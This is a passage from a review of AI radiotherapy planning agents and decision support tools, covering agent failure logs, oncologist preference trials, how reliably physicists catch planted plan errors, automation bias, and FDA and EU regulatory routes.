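| Patient 30, first run | Maximum dose in the target | Under 26.5 Gy | 27.5–28.2 Gy |
| Patient 30, second run | Maximum dose in the target | Under 26.5 Gy | 26.9–28.1 Gy |

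In all 88 of its replies across the 39 runs, the model named exactly the goals that had failed in the data it received. But its instructions included no option to stop or ask for review, so it proposed new priorities each time.

In Patient 30's second run, the instructions told the model to write "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts. The maximum dose failed ten times, but the model never wrote the flag. The software showed it only the three most recent attempts and never the attempt number, so four failures were never visible at once. On the seventh attempt, the model applied the rule to the three visible attempts and held off on writing the flag.

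The logs showed another fault in Patient 27's first run. On the ninth attempt, the model shortened its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis, and only the first objective reached the planning system. The system could not calculate a dose on that attempt or the next, so the log repeated the results from the eighth attempt. Someone who checked only the final values would have missed the fault.

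No one knows whether the four runs could have met their goals. Patient 27's two runs failed on different goals, which could mean that sparing the brain conflicted with covering the target. But different priorities, or changes that SAGE could not make, might have solved the problem.

### When an agent should ask for help

Nusrat and Thind conclude that an agent needs an explicit action for stopping and requesting review, a rule for when to use it, and the information that rule depends on. SAGE lacked the action, and in Patient 30's second run it also lacked the information. The full agent in OpenGray had both, but its rule required a proof that the agent usually failed to find.

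Ordinary software could supply some of what was missing. The program running SAGE already counted attempts and stopped at ten, so it could have referred the case itself. None of the 35 successful runs needed more than four dose calculations, so a rule that referred a case after five failed calculations would have caught all four stuck runs without interrupting a successful one. This rule looks good partly because it was chosen after seeing these logs, so a clinic would have to test it on new patients.

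Arithmetic checks would also be easy to add, but they catch only the conflicts their designers anticipated. Developers could tune a system to OpenGray's published tasks, so Nusrat and Thind plan to keep some types of conflict secret in future versions. They recommend testing agents on tasks with known answers before clinical use, auditing their logs afterwards, and reporting results for each task alongside the dose.

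RadOncGym shows that allowing an agent to stop does not ensure that it stops with an acceptable plan. In the main test by Miao and colleagues, the language model can propose priorities, request a full optimization or end the search, but it cannot refer a case. It ended the search itself in 599 of 600 cases, yet only 20.5% of the final plans met every clinical criterion.

The model was nevertheless good at choosing priorities. It reduced the average violation of the dose limits by 0.61 Gy, compared with 0.23 Gy for the best standard search method with the same number of full optimizations. A version on a fixed schedule, which could not choose when to optimize or stop, reduced it by 0.59 Gy. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the priorities, and the results give little evidence of how well the model decides when to stop.

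RadOncGym also shows why an agent should not refer every plan that misses a goal. The expert reference plans met all the criteria in only 15.0% of cases, so missing one is normal in head-and-neck planning. If the agent referred every miss, about four in five of its plans would go to a human, who might soon stop reading the reasons for referral. Referrals would be more useful if the agent named the goals in conflict, said whether it had proved the conflict or only failed to resolve it, and asked the oncologist which goal to relax.

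OpenGray cannot yet show whether an agent would make that distinction well. Its achievable tasks tighten only the spinal cord limit. None includes a large overlap between target and mandible that is just within the allowance, so a system that referred every large overlap would lose no points for excessive caution. The benchmark also covers only one cancer site, two kinds of contradiction and 30 evaluation patients, and the log audit covers one agent at one hospital.

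Goals classed as achievable may not be achievable on a real machine. Nusrat and Thind optimized the plans without machine limits, and none of the 540 submitted plans met the complexity limit used for the reference plans in the same data. With realistic limits, some of the stored plans might no longer work, and the right decision for those patients could change from submitting a plan to referring the case.

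## How well human review works when the patient will be treated

When OpenGray's systems planned for achievable goals, about a quarter of the plans they submitted missed at least one of those goals. A clinic that used such a planner would rely on its reviewers to notice the misses. Researchers have tested reviewers by asking oncologists to choose between machine and human plans, and by hiding errors in plans to see who caught them. None of the planners in these tests used reinforcement learning, but reviewers look at the same dose maps and histograms whatever method produced the plan.

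### Blind choices in simulation and in real treatment

Chris McIntosh and others at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto built a planner for prostate cancer that learned from the plans of 99 past patients. For each new patient, it finds the most similar past patients and infers a treatment from theirs. *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an account by the centre's own hospital network, UHN, reports that the group tested the planner on 100 patients and published the results in *Nature Medicine*.

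In the simulation phase, seven radiation oncologists compared the machine's plan with the human one for 50 patients who had already been treated. Nine oncologists then made the same comparison for 50 patients who were about to start treatment, and each patient received the chosen plan once it had passed the usual checks. The oncologists did not know which plan the machine had made. A separate consensus review assessed which plan complied better with clinical guidelines. The figures below come from a news report, *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (Bassett, 2021), and from *ASTRO 2022* (UroToday, 2022), an account of a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers.

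| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan clinically acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| Better plan chosen, whoever made it | 85% | 72% |
| Machine plan chosen when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 to 47 hours. Berlin said the planning step itself took about 60 minutes before and 10 minutes after, so nearly all of the time saved came from other steps.

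The study's best-known result is that oncologists picked the machine's plan 83% of the time in simulation but only 61% of the time in real treatment. Hospital Healthcare gives the p-value for this fall as 0.02. The machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases. An oncologist who always picked the better plan would therefore have picked the machine's at about that rate, which is close to the simulation figure and well above the one for real treatment.

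In the other 20% of cases, where the human plan was better, oncologists chose it roughly 57% of the time in simulation and 76% in real treatment, judging from the table. Each phase had only about ten such patients, so the rise could be due to chance. But the pattern looks more like a general shift towards human plans than greater care, because greater care should have raised the overall share of cases in which oncologists chose the better plan.

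### Why oncologists chose fewer machine plans

McIntosh's group attributes the fall mainly to a change in "the perception and preference of the treating physician", as quoted in Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*. Oncologists can still guess a plan's origin when it is hidden, and the researchers used these guesses to work out who favoured which source. Two of the nine oncologists accounted for most of the preference for human plans. This weakens any general claim about how doctors behave when a patient will be treated, because two different oncologists might have produced a different result. If those two did not take part in the simulation, some of the fall reflects a change in who was reviewing.

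Thomas Purdie, the study's senior author, offered a milder explanation in an interview for *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021). He said that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to the kind they had used before. Familiarity is a reasonable basis for choosing between similar plans, since oncologists have seen how earlier patients fared on the familiar kind. It is a weaker explanation for why they passed over machine plans that the consensus review had ranked higher.

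The consensus ranking could also be wrong for some patients. Neha Vapiwala, an oncologist outside the study, told Bassett that a plan can look perfect by the guidelines while a doctor's experience with similar patients favours a different one. Treating oncologists may also know things about their own patients that a guideline score leaves out. Some of the "inferior" choices may therefore have been good ones, but only long-term outcomes could show which.

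A decline in the quality of the machine's plans is the least likely cause. The share of acceptable plans fell from 92% to 86%, but the machine's plans were still the better ones about as often as before.

The reluctance may also have been temporary. Berlin reported that oncologists later chose machine plans for about 80% of more than 100 further patients. That matches how often the machine's plan had been better, but it does not show that they chose it for the right patients. The figure could reflect either growing trust or growing habit. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch for this kind of technology.

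### Later prospective tests

The same centre ran another blind test for brain tumours. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024) gave the treating oncologists one machine plan and one or two manual plans for each of 61 patients about to receive 54 Gy. The oncologists accepted 93% of the machine plans and 94% of the manual ones. Machine plans made up 34.5% of the plans they saw, and they chose the machine plan for 36.1% of patients.

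Tsang and colleagues conclude that bias did not affect the result. However, an even split could also occur if a bias against the machine plans offset a preference for their lower dose. Those plans gave normal brain tissue about 1 Gy less on average, so an unbiased oncologist might have chosen them more often than chance.

The oncologists also tried to guess which plan came from the machine. Tsang and colleagues report 28 correct guesses out of 58, which they give as 51.7%, although it is 48.3%. They found no significant difference from the 34.5% expected by chance. But random guessing would produce at least 28 correct answers only about 1 time in 40. The oncologists could probably recognize some of the machine's plans, which makes blinding less reliable in any study of this kind.

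Machine-learning planning for prostate brachytherapy has also been tested in a prospective trial. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, it did no worse than manual planning on the dose measured at implantation and 30 days later. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* reports that planning for 41 patients took 2.4 minutes with machine learning and 43 minutes by hand. About the same share of plans needed changes with either method.

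More recent papers mainly report on routine use. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (July 2026) comes from one hospital that plans head-and-neck treatments automatically. Physicians there preferred the automatic plans in most initial comparisons. The automatic plans also gave lower doses to healthy organs, and this continued over the next 1,000 consecutive patients. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (August 2026) lists acceptance rates of 86% to 87% in three earlier prospective studies, though planners in one study had first adjusted the plans by hand. It warns that moving from a study to routine use brings new challenges.

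A high acceptance rate suggests that the planners produce good plans, but it is little evidence of how well the reviewers judge them, because a reviewer who approved every plan would produce a rate of 100%.

### How many errors physicists catch

In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined three years of one hospital's incident reports. They found 356 potentially serious errors that had arisen before the physics review. About half (180) were of a kind the review could detect. Of these, 125 reached the review, and the physicists caught 47 (38%).

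Incident reports omit errors that nobody noticed, which makes reviewers look better than they are. They may also omit errors that a physicist fixed without reporting, which makes reviewers look worse.

Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know which errors are there. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, hid 17 common and serious errors in six mock patient charts and asked eight physicists to review them as usual. The table gives the study's highest and lowest reported detection rates. The isocentre is the point around which the treatment machine rotates, so a misplaced one shifts the whole treatment.

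| Planted error | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the image used to position the patient | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |
| All errors | 67% | 58–75% |

Physicists were good at finding errors when they could compare two things that should match, such as a plan and its prescription, but bad at finding errors in the material the rest of the plan was based on. If the planner used the wrong scan, for example, the outlines, dose and histograms can all be consistent with one another and still be wrong for the patient.

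The overall detection rate of 67% is probably higher than in ordinary work, because mock charts contain far more errors than real ones and reviewers who keep finding errors keep looking for more. Physicians do no better in such tests. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which physicians missed 45% of simulated errors during chart rounds, the meetings where they review one another's plans.

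### Planted errors in automated plans

The Radiation Planning Assistant, from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, is a web-based tool for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A clinic uploads a CT scan and enters the prescription in a form, and the software outlines the organs and designs the plan. By February 2026 it had been in clinical use for more than a year, according to *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software*. Its developers have tested its users unusually often.

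Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested a prototype for prostate cancer. The user has to enter the prescription and the margin, a few millimetres added around the target to allow for movement and imprecise positioning. The researchers entered wrong values for 5 of 20 patients and asked five physicists to review all the plans. The wrong prescriptions were 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, and the wrong margins were 3 mm all round instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere.

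Court and colleagues report that the five physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. However, their list of cases contains only two wrong prescriptions. Four physicists caught one and three caught the other, so the rate may be 70%.

The physicists did much worse on margins. Two never checked them and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also objected to most of the correct margins.

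| Physicist | Wrong margins flagged | Correct margins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 of 4 each | 0 of 16 each |
| C | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| D | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 |
| E | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 |

Together, the physicists raised 43 objections to margins, of which 12 were right. Physicians who received reports with this many false alarms would soon learn to ignore them. Physicist C's perfect detection rate is little evidence of skill, because C flagged 18 of the 20 cases.

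The histograms could not have revealed the error, because they looked fine for the target as the software had drawn it. When Court and colleagues recalculated them with the correct margins, the dose that 98% of the prostate target received fell from a median of 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. A planning agent would miss the same error, since it can earn a full score on a target that is too small.

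The researchers added "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the affected targets and later gave the physicists an extra outline for comparison, but neither aid helped. Measuring a three-dimensional margin by hand is difficult, and different planning systems draw the same margin slightly differently, which probably explains many of the false alarms. All five physicists worked at the same institution, so another group might do better or worse.

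### Who thinks it is their job to check

An earlier study, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), tested the points at which a user has to approve something before the Radiation Planning Assistant continues. Participants were told only that they were evaluating how easy the software was to use.

Four residents caught 75% of the errors planted in the prescription forms. Two of them missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes in a dense list. The developers then arranged the choices by left and right side, and five new residents caught every error. The groups were tiny, but this was the largest improvement after any software change in these studies.

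At the next step, five radiation therapists checked CT scans for errors. Four caught them all. The fifth pointed out all the errors aloud, but then got distracted and approved every scan.

Four physicists then approved the organ outlines. The first caught one of two errors before the researchers had to stop and fix a software fault. The other three reviewed a set missing ten slices of a target outline, and none noticed, so their approval gave no protection against that error. They treated the approval as a step needed to move the case along. Several also said that judging outlines was a physician's job and that they did not feel comfortable questioning one.

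Confidence was a poor guide to performance. The distracted therapist rated their confidence 5 out of 5, and so did a resident who had missed half of the errors.

### Reliance on automated output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant looked for it with a standard form of risk analysis. A team lists everything that could go wrong and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it would occur, how severe it would be and how likely it would be to go unnoticed. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk number of up to 1,000.

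Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, scored 113 causes of failure with and without a set of extra checks. The checks lowered the average risk score, which multiplies likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, from 91 to 68. They did not reduce one of the largest risks, that a physician approves a plan without reviewing it thoroughly. The team considered this unlikely (3) but gave it the maximum of 10 for both severity and difficulty of detection, for a risk score of 300. The record of an approval does not show how long the physician studied the plan.

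In *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools*, a later analysis of 290 possible failures, Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021) list automation bias, operator errors and software errors among the causes of the ten failures with the highest risk numbers. They removed unnecessary data entry and improved the training, then scored the failures again. The highest risk number fell from 486 to 288. The same team made the changes and estimated their effect, so the drop reflects expert expectations rather than observed user behavior.

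*Multicentre prospective risk analysis* (2025), which examined a fully automated workflow, also rated the steps where people interact with the software as riskier than the technical steps. The main concerns were that staff might be unable to judge the output for patients unlike those the software was trained on, and that they might lose the skill to do so.

None of these studies measures automation bias directly. Court and colleagues had no comparison group that reviewed human-made plans with the same wrong margins, and physicists might have missed the errors in those plans too. The Toronto oncologists, if anything, trusted the machine's plans too little.

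The two findings can both be true. In Toronto, each oncologist had to choose between two plans side by side. In routine use, a reviewer usually gets one finished plan to approve, so accepting it takes little effort and rejecting it causes delay. The clinicians who tested ARCliDS also differed widely in how much they followed it. A clinic can't assume that its reviewers will be too trusting or too sceptical, and may well have some of each.

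### When two checks miss the same errors

When hospitals doubt that a single check is enough, they add another. The second check helps less if its reviewer misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two successive checks each catch 60% of errors when used alone. The table shows what happens to 100 errors that go through both.

| How the misses are related | Caught first | Caught second | Slip through |
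|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Partly shared | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Identical | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If the checks fail independently, the share of errors that both miss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and the share is 40%. Between these cases, the share is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The middle row has ρ = 0.5. The share can also fall below 16% if the second check concentrates on what the first tends to miss.

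Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If the five error types in the table of planted errors were equally common, one physicist would catch 62% of errors on average. Multiplying the average miss rate by itself gives a 15% chance that two physicists would both miss an error. Calculating that chance for each error type and then averaging gives 28%, mostly because neither physicist would notice the wrong CT scan. The table lists the easiest and hardest of the planted errors, so the gap between the two estimates would be smaller over the full range.

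Relying on the same information has a similar effect. If a target has the wrong margin, a physician and a physicist who look at the same histogram will both see good coverage. The second reviewer may also be less careful because the first has already approved the plan. Court and colleagues told their physicists to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan, as would normally happen, but did not test whether this made them less careful.

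Software checks can also fail together. The Radiation Planning Assistant uses two methods to find the isocentre from three markers on the patient's skin, and flags the case if the results disagree. Kisling and colleagues still gave this step the highest remaining risk number, 315, because other objects on the skin, such as wires, can make both methods less reliable.

The literature often cites more hopeful figures for combined checks. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, cite work by Eric Ford and others in which physics review detected 63% of errors and all the usual checks together detected 97%. Health Imaging's *AAPM* reports Ford's finding that a combination of common checks would have prevented more than 90% of potential incidents.

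Studies of this type identify which checks could have caught each error. *A quantification of the effectiveness of standard QA measures*, for example, compared 250 near-misses with 13 standard checks. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* describes a figure of 60% for physics review as what the review would achieve if performed perfectly. In Gopan and colleagues' incident records, however, physicists caught only 38% of the errors they could have caught. The 97% is therefore better read as an upper limit, but it does support using different kinds of checks, because they cover different errors.

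### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most direct evidence is on checklists. Nealon and colleagues planted errors in automated plans and asked eight physicists to review ten plans without a checklist and, two weeks later, ten other plans with one. The physicists caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. Everyone used the checklist second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

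They then shortened the list from 90 items to 18, because most of the physicists had found it too long, and randomly assigned residents to work with or without the shorter list. Residents without it caught 21 of 40 errors (53%) and those with it caught 21 of 30 (70%), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Some residents in the checklist group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

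In both tests, the planted errors came from the same risk analysis that had shaped the checklist, so the results show that a checklist helps people find the errors on it. It might not help with an error that nobody had thought of, and might even draw attention away from it. Some errors were hard to find even with the checklist. Only 17% of the residents using it noticed that the dose did not cover the target as intended.

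Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that automated plan checks could have caught 29% of the detectable errors in their hospital's records and 64% of those in an international database. These figures estimate potential, not performance in use, but software avoids the errors people make when they are tired or assume somebody else has looked. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* adds that tedious manual checks can distract physicists from the overall quality of a plan, so automating those checks may also improve the human review.

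An automated check is well suited to catching wrong margins. A user types the margin into a form, so a program could instantly compare it with the protocol, whereas physicists struggled to measure it on the scan. Court and colleagues are adding default margins for each hospital and a warning when a user changes them. They have not yet tested either, and users will start to ignore the warning if it appears too often.

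An independent dose calculation can detect only faults in the planning system's own calculation. It would not have detected any of the wrong margins in Court and colleagues' study, nor would it detect a badly drawn organ during online adaptation. Kisling and colleagues included one among their extra checks, but they rated the effect of those checks by expert judgement and did not measure it.

The last remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's output, because people are less easily swayed by a suggestion once they have written down their own view. This remedy has the least evidence. The clinicians who tested ARCliDS all chose a dose before seeing the agent's, so there was no comparison group, and the Radiation Planning Assistant's developers have not tried it.

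Committing first is easy when the judgement is a single number, such as a dose per fraction. An oncologist can't write down a whole treatment plan in advance, but could note which organ to protect first and what dose to it would be unacceptable. A physicist could write down the expected prescription and margins from the protocol before opening the plan. That would have made the two physicists who never checked margins think about them, but it would not have helped the other three measure them correctly. Committing first could also make reviewers hold on to a wrong first opinion. Researchers could test committing first cheaply by planting errors in a set of plans, randomly assigning half of the reviewers to do it, and counting the errors caught and the false alarms.

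## What regulators and professional bodies require before clinical use

Reviewers miss many errors, but regulators still rely on them. In June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared RadOncAI, a program that predicts achievable doses for head-and-neck patients (FDA, 2026). Its stated use requires a qualified professional to review, revise and approve its output. A company that wanted to sell ARCliDS would face quite different rules from one selling a planning agent like the virtual treatment planner.

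### When decision support counts as a medical device

In 2016 the US Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions from regulation as a medical device. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets those conditions. The assessments of ARCliDS below apply the guidance's reasoning.

| Condition | ARCliDS | Planning agent |
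|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Probably fails, because it uses texture measures from PET scans | Fails |
| Uses accepted medical information | Doubtful for its gene variants and blood proteins | Fails |
| Offers options and does not direct treatment | Doubtful, because it recommends one dose | Fails |
| Lets the clinician independently review the basis of the recommendation | Doubtful | Makes no difference |

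The planning agent clearly counts as a device. The first device on FDA's list of examples is software that creates a radiotherapy plan from a patient's scans "for review by an HCP" (a health care professional). This software fails the first three conditions for exemption, so a physician's approval cannot exempt it. The virtual treatment planner also produces a treatment plan, and it operates a planning system that is itself a device, even if its maker argues that it analyses no images because it takes only dose-volume histograms as input.

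Niraula and colleagues describe ARCliDS as a medical device, and FDA's examples support that description. A tool that suggests treatment for cognitive impairment from a patient's diagnosis, age and preferences can avoid enforcement of device requirements, but not if it also analyses PET scans. A tool that predicts heart disease can also avoid enforcement unless it uses genetic data with no established relevance.

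FDA's 2022 guidance drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is little help to ARCliDS, since oncologists can reasonably choose among several doses.

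Independent review is therefore decisive only for software that passes the other three tests. A simple tool that listed dose options from published guidelines, using a patient's age, cirrhosis and radiology report, might escape regulation, even though its bad suggestions could do as much harm as ARCliDS's.

FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it learned from, how they validated it and which patient inputs are missing. One of its examples, a breast-screening tool trained on 100,000 cases, fails the condition because doctors cannot see which inputs it considered, whether the test data were independent or which variables drove the recommendation. The resident who asked whether ARCliDS's training patients had received durvalumab wanted this kind of information.

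FDA also excludes urgent decisions, because clinicians have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias. Replanning while a patient lies on the table might well be excluded for this reason too. But the condition mainly concerns what clinicians can find out about a recommendation. Although FDA says some developers may need to test usability, it sets no minimum share of bad recommendations that clinicians must catch.

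### How planning software reaches the US market

FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists planning systems in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Their makers normally use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

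RadOncAI's predicate was Oncospace, another program that guides planners towards achievable doses. FDA's summary compares their head-and-neck tests.

| | Oncospace | RadOncAI |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients tested | 19 | 500 |
| Margin for extra dose to organs | 8 Gy | 3 Gy |
| Results within the margin | Organ doses, across 27 organs | All 21 organ measures |
| Separate review by oncologists | – | 50 cases, three oncologists |

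RadOncAI's evidence is much stronger than its predicate's. An 8 Gy margin is very wide for a parotid gland with a dose goal of 26 Gy. Even 3 Gy could matter for some patients, and a device can pass a test of average differences even if the differences for individual patients fall well outside the margin.

The three oncologists judged all 50 plans acceptable. If those cases were a random sample, the true share of unacceptable plans could still be as high as about 6%.

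RadOncAI does not make the final plan, so a planning agent would have to show more, including that the treatment machine can deliver its plans. However, it would not necessarily need a clinical study. According to the consultancy Innolitics, RaySearch needed no clinical data for the 2019 clearance of RayStation 8.1, a planning system with machine-learning features. It relied on bench tests and used the previous version as the predicate.

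A predicate for ARCliDS would be harder to find. The closest candidate may be software that helps clinicians decide whether to replan partway through treatment. Innolitics' *ART.1-US* describes one such product, which FDA cleared in May 2026 without a prospective study. The product uses each day's scan to calculate the dose the patient has actually received. Its tests required the calculated dose to differ from a reference calculation by no more than 5% of the prescribed dose in at least 80% of cases. A physicist can check such a calculation, but ARCliDS predicts how a tumour and a lung will respond to a dose the patient has not yet received.

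FDA could reasonably treat that as a new intended use. The company would then need either a De Novo request, for new devices of low or moderate risk, or premarket approval, the most demanding route. Few AI products take either route. By Innolitics' count, 84 of the 86 AI devices authorized in the second quarter of 2026 used 510(k), and the other two used De Novo. A trial in which ARCliDS influenced real doses would probably also need FDA's permission before it began, because a wrong dose can cause serious injury.

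### Updating a model after clearance

RadOncAI's models are locked, meaning they do not learn from new patients and users cannot change them. ARCliDS has a learning mode that Niraula and colleagues say could run in the clinic alongside its normal operation. Under the ordinary rules, an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

Since December 2022, US law has allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes intended updates in advance so that FDA can review them with the original product. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025)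 explains that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission.

The previous version, from December 2024, allows both manual and automatic updates ("continuous learning"). If a company departs from its plan, for instance by releasing a model that failed its own test, the device generally becomes illegal to sell. To guard against gradual drift, the law also requires a competitor that uses an updated product as its predicate to compare its own product with the version FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan.

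A plan for updating a model needs a reliable test of each update, which ARCliDS's maker would struggle to provide. The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different hospitals. Suppose the maker collects data from 20 new lung patients, of whom about five develop pneumonitis. The current model misses half of such cases, so the maker decides that an update may miss no more than two of the five. An update as good as the current model would fail this test half the time, and one that misses 70% of cases would pass about one time in six.

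Later updates to ARCliDS would also be harder to validate against clinicians' decisions, because those decisions are no longer independent of the system once clinicians have seen its recommendations. If a retrained model matches their decisions, the match may only reflect the earlier version's influence on them.

A planning agent is easier to retest, because its maker can rerun it on hundreds of stored cases after each update. The test should report results for each organ separately, because a retrained agent could keep the same average score while moving dose from the parotids to the larynx. If a planner is built on a hosted language model, its maker would also have to control when the supplier changes the model.

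Change plans are already used in radiotherapy. 510k Database, which republishes FDA records, lists one for MIM Software's image-processing software, cleared in March 2026. But according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K260509*, that product's category excludes plan optimization and adaptive algorithms. Neither RadOncAI (FDA, 2026) nor the RayStation version cleared in December 2025 (FDA, 2025) has a change plan.

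### The European Union's device rules and human-oversight duty

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts software that directly influences a radiotherapy machine's performance, which usually includes planning systems, in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. Software that informs treatment decisions is classified by the harm a wrong decision could do. It belongs in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible damage. ARCliDS plausibly belongs in class III, since too much radiation can kill and too little can let a tumour return.

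Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, but the maker of a class IIb planning agent may be able to rely on existing data, including data on an equivalent product. In either class, a notified body (an independent organization designated by a member state) must assess the product before sale.

Medical AI that needs this outside assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

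These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), postponed them. They will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, and to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The original date for regulated products was 2 August 2027.

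The duties may change before they take effect. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. The final text would determine how far Article 14 applies directly to ARCliDS or a planning agent.

ARCliDS is easy to override but hard to interpret correctly, partly because its measure of uncertainty can be misleading. An agent that sets the machine directly is easier to interpret but harder to override, since rejecting its plan may mean starting again. Article 14 covers both difficulties but doesn't specify how well oversight must work. A provider could offer clear displays and good training and still not know whether reviewers would notice a wrong target margin.

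The AI Act also lets a provider specify changes in advance, much as FDA does. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the original assessment covered.

### What reporting standards and radiotherapy bodies add

Reporting standards make weak studies easier to recognize, though they do not decide whether a product may be sold. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers small, early studies in which clinicians use an AI system in real care. Researchers following it should report who the users were, how they were trained, when and why they disagreed with the system, whether they changed their minds, and what errors occurred. The ARCliDS user study reported several of these items, but it used cases from past patients.

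SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, extend existing standards for clinical trials. SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol and CONSORT-AI to the published results. Researchers running a trial of ARCliDS would have to state which version they used, what happened when a blood protein measurement was missing, how the recommendation contributed to the oncologist's decision, and how they analysed the system's errors. They could follow every item and still choose a poor outcome measure, such as agreement with usual practice.

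Radiotherapy's professional bodies advise clinics on what to do after buying a product, but they do not license products. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) and its European counterpart, ESTRO, published a joint guideline in 2024 on developing, validating and reporting AI models in radiotherapy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued training guidance in 2023 that gives medical physicists a role in choosing, commissioning and monitoring AI tools.

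Commissioning means testing a tool in the clinic that will use it, before it affects any patient. Chow explains that approval elsewhere isn't enough because dose-prediction models depend heavily on the practice of the institutions that supplied their training data. A clinic should deliberately include unusual patients in its tests, because a test of 20 ordinary cases has a 36% chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 20.

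The same approach separates the two products in later checks.

| | Planning agent | ARCliDS |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Replan past local patients, including unusual ones, and measure some plans on the machine | Compare predicted and actual outcomes in past local patients |
| Routine testing | Repeat a fixed set of cases after every software update | Repeat fixed cases, and track outcomes for months or years |
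| Check for each patient | Second dose calculation, and measurement where possible | Check the inputs and whether the patient resembles the training patients |

These checks apply ordinary quality assurance, and the list does not come from any one guideline. For ARCliDS, none of the checks in the last row can show that the recommended dose is right.

### Which evidence each rule demands

Evidence for these agents can be put in order of how close it comes to showing that patients benefit.

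| Evidence | What it can show | Role in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with past decisions | The agent resembles clinicians, who may have been wrong | Can support a 510(k), but says little about benefit |
| Dose quality | Plans meet their goals and the machine can deliver them | The main evidence for clearing planning software, and for commissioning |
| Blind preference | Clinicians like the plans without knowing their source | Optional supporting evidence |
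| Prospective use | The agent works with current patients and staff | DECIDE-AI covers early studies; regulators may require it for new uses |
| Patient outcome | Patients live longer or suffer less harm | SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI cover the trials; no general requirement for planning software |

Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor the FDA's condition on independent review corresponds to any row. Both concern how people can use a system, and a company could meet either with a product that has never improved anyone's treatment.

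A planning agent can move through these stages of testing one at a time. ARCliDS has so far been compared with past decisions and tried by clinicians on past patients. Good dose maps or blinded clinician preferences would add little support for it, because its central claim is about patient outcomes, which even experts misjudged before the RTOG 0617 trial.

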